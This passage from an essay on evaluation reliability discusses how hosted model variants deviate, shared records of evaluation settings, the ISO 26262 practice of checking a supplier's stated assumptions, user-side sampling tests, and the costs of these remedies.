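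An honest host may still handle some requests incorrectly, perhaps because a few of its machines have a different setup. If 2% of requests reach such a machine at random, a single request will usually be fine, but a task with 50 requests has a 64% chance of reaching one at least once. Wu and colleagues found some support for this concern across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models. Occasional large deviations had little detectable relation to scores on short science questions but coincided with lower scores on longer command-line tasks, though seven cases are too few to establish the cause.

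Choosing the standard is also difficult. *DiFR* (2025) reliably detected small changes in settings when the tester's hardware and software exactly matched the host's. But results for the largest of its three models varied noticeably when only the hardware or the serving program changed. A strict test could therefore fail a host that had done nothing wrong.

Price is a poor substitute for testing. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular open models but differed much more in speed and in how much text they accept at once.

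### Shared records of evaluation settings

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common format for evaluation results. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. The last field matters because a score of 0.31 may be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test. A record can also link to every question and answer.

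The format mainly records assumptions about settings and environment. It accepts incomplete records but marks a missing temperature as missing instead of filling in a default. Programs convert results from three common harnesses, including EleutherAI's and HELM, so evaluators do not have to copy the settings by hand. The database keeps conflicting results, such as LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, as separate valid records.

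By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, only 2% of the records named the platform that served the model, and less than 25% gave settings such as temperature. The format cannot recover settings that an evaluator never published, but it shows that they are missing.

The project's researchers also reran some of HELM's tests and converted both sets of results to the format. Most results matched, and the researchers traced the mismatches to faults in the procedure. This is better evidence of usefulness than the size of the collection, though it does not show that ordinary users compare scores more carefully as a result.

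The rules for choosing fields also limit what the format can reveal. A setting could get its own field only if at least one existing harness or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and they expected others to be able to supply it. Contributors can put anything else in a general field for extra details, but an evaluator who does not realise that briefly exceeding the memory limit will stop a task is unlikely to mention it there.

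### Checks by the new user

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a rule for components developed without knowledge of the vehicle they will go into. It calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier must state the assumptions behind the design, including what the component will do and what the rest of the car will provide. The company that builds the component into a car must then establish that those assumptions hold in that car.

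Suppose a chip detects a motor fault within 20 milliseconds, and its maker assumes that the car will cut the power within the next 50. In one car, cutting the power takes 60 milliseconds, so the assumption is false. If the fault becomes dangerous only after 100 milliseconds, the total of 80 may still be safe, and the company can justify the difference. If cutting the power took 90 milliseconds instead, the total would be 110, and the company would have to change the car or the chip.

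The rule can cover any assumption the supplier states. It improves on a model card by making a particular party responsible for checking each assumption. For instance, the supplier of a probe could state that its threshold is valid for only one version of a model, and the buyer would then have to set the threshold again after an update. The standard describes a procedure but does not show that it works. AI components are also often harder to check, because many of their conditions have no numerical value like 50 milliseconds.

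Irregular plans something similar after the incidents in its simulated networks. It wants to document each test's setup, assumptions and parameters, agree on them with the customer, and recheck its environments before each run. The agreement could record all five kinds of assumption, while the recheck concerns the environment.

Checking beforehand is especially valuable in these tests because the logs are hard to monitor. The model is supposed to attack something, so most security software will flag its legitimate actions as well as its mistakes. Irregular also plans to have an internal team challenge its beliefs about containment. These are only promises so far, and the company has not published results showing whether they work.

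A commentary in SC Media proposes that every test run leave a dated record of the harness version, the permitted targets and the network access actually in force. A promise of isolation would not be enough. If the evaluator later found a fault, even through someone else's test, it could use these records to tell each customer whether their runs had used the faulty setup. This would not prevent the first failure, but it could shorten the search for others.

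### Conditions that nobody thought to list

The most serious objection to documentation is that people can list only the conditions they know matter. Collins's laser builders could not have warned others about inductance they thought insignificant. Contracts, model cards and the supplier's list under ISO 26262 all have this weakness, and more fields or stricter laws would not remove it.

But a test in the new setting does not need the list. The K2 verifier had no entry for an undeclared argument or an empty message, but it compared the number of valid tool calls. That number was far too low, so the contributor looked for the reasons. Once people had found the conditions, Moonshot could build them into the template and vLLM could warn its users. Testing can therefore add to the documentation as well as make up for its gaps.

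A test can miss rare errors. If a user checks 200 random items and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would need to check about 3,000 items and find no errors. She may also have to test again when her traffic changes.

A list can make such a test much more efficient. If drawings are 0.1% of the pictures on her site, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. If she learns from the filter's card that its training set had no drawings, she can collect 200 drawings and test the filter on them. She would still need the random sample to cover conditions the producer did not know about.

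### What the remedies cost

The published costs are hard to compare directly because different people pay them, at different times.

| Remedy | Reported or estimated cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model card | About 40 minutes (Liang and colleagues) | Producer, for each model |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | About 15 hours on two servers with 8 processors each (Kimi) | Host, for each setup |
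| Reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever | Up to $370,000 (IBM Research) | Anyone who cannot reuse the records |
| Checking 200 items by hand | A little over 3 hours at one minute each | Each new user, perhaps repeatedly |

A card seems to take the least time overall because its producer writes it once for everyone. If 1,000 users each checked 200 items, they would spend about 3,300 hours in total. A Hugging Face employee took 40 minutes to describe a popular existing model, but a producer who wanted to find out which of forty settings mattered would have to run experiments, which could take much longer than writing down the answer.

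The Kimi test uses 240 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost $480, which is little for a company with thousands of customers but a lot for a hobbyist trying out a model. So it makes sense for hosts to run the test and publish the results, as Moonshot intends with its public ranking. A customer could then focus on testing the conditions that only she knows about, such as the pictures people upload to her site.

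The $370,000 estimate of what sharing could save leaves out the more expensive tests of agents and reasoning models. The actual saving is probably much smaller, because nobody would need to repeat all the tests it counts at once. Records also save money only if they are detailed enough for others to rely on, and most still omit the sampling temperature.
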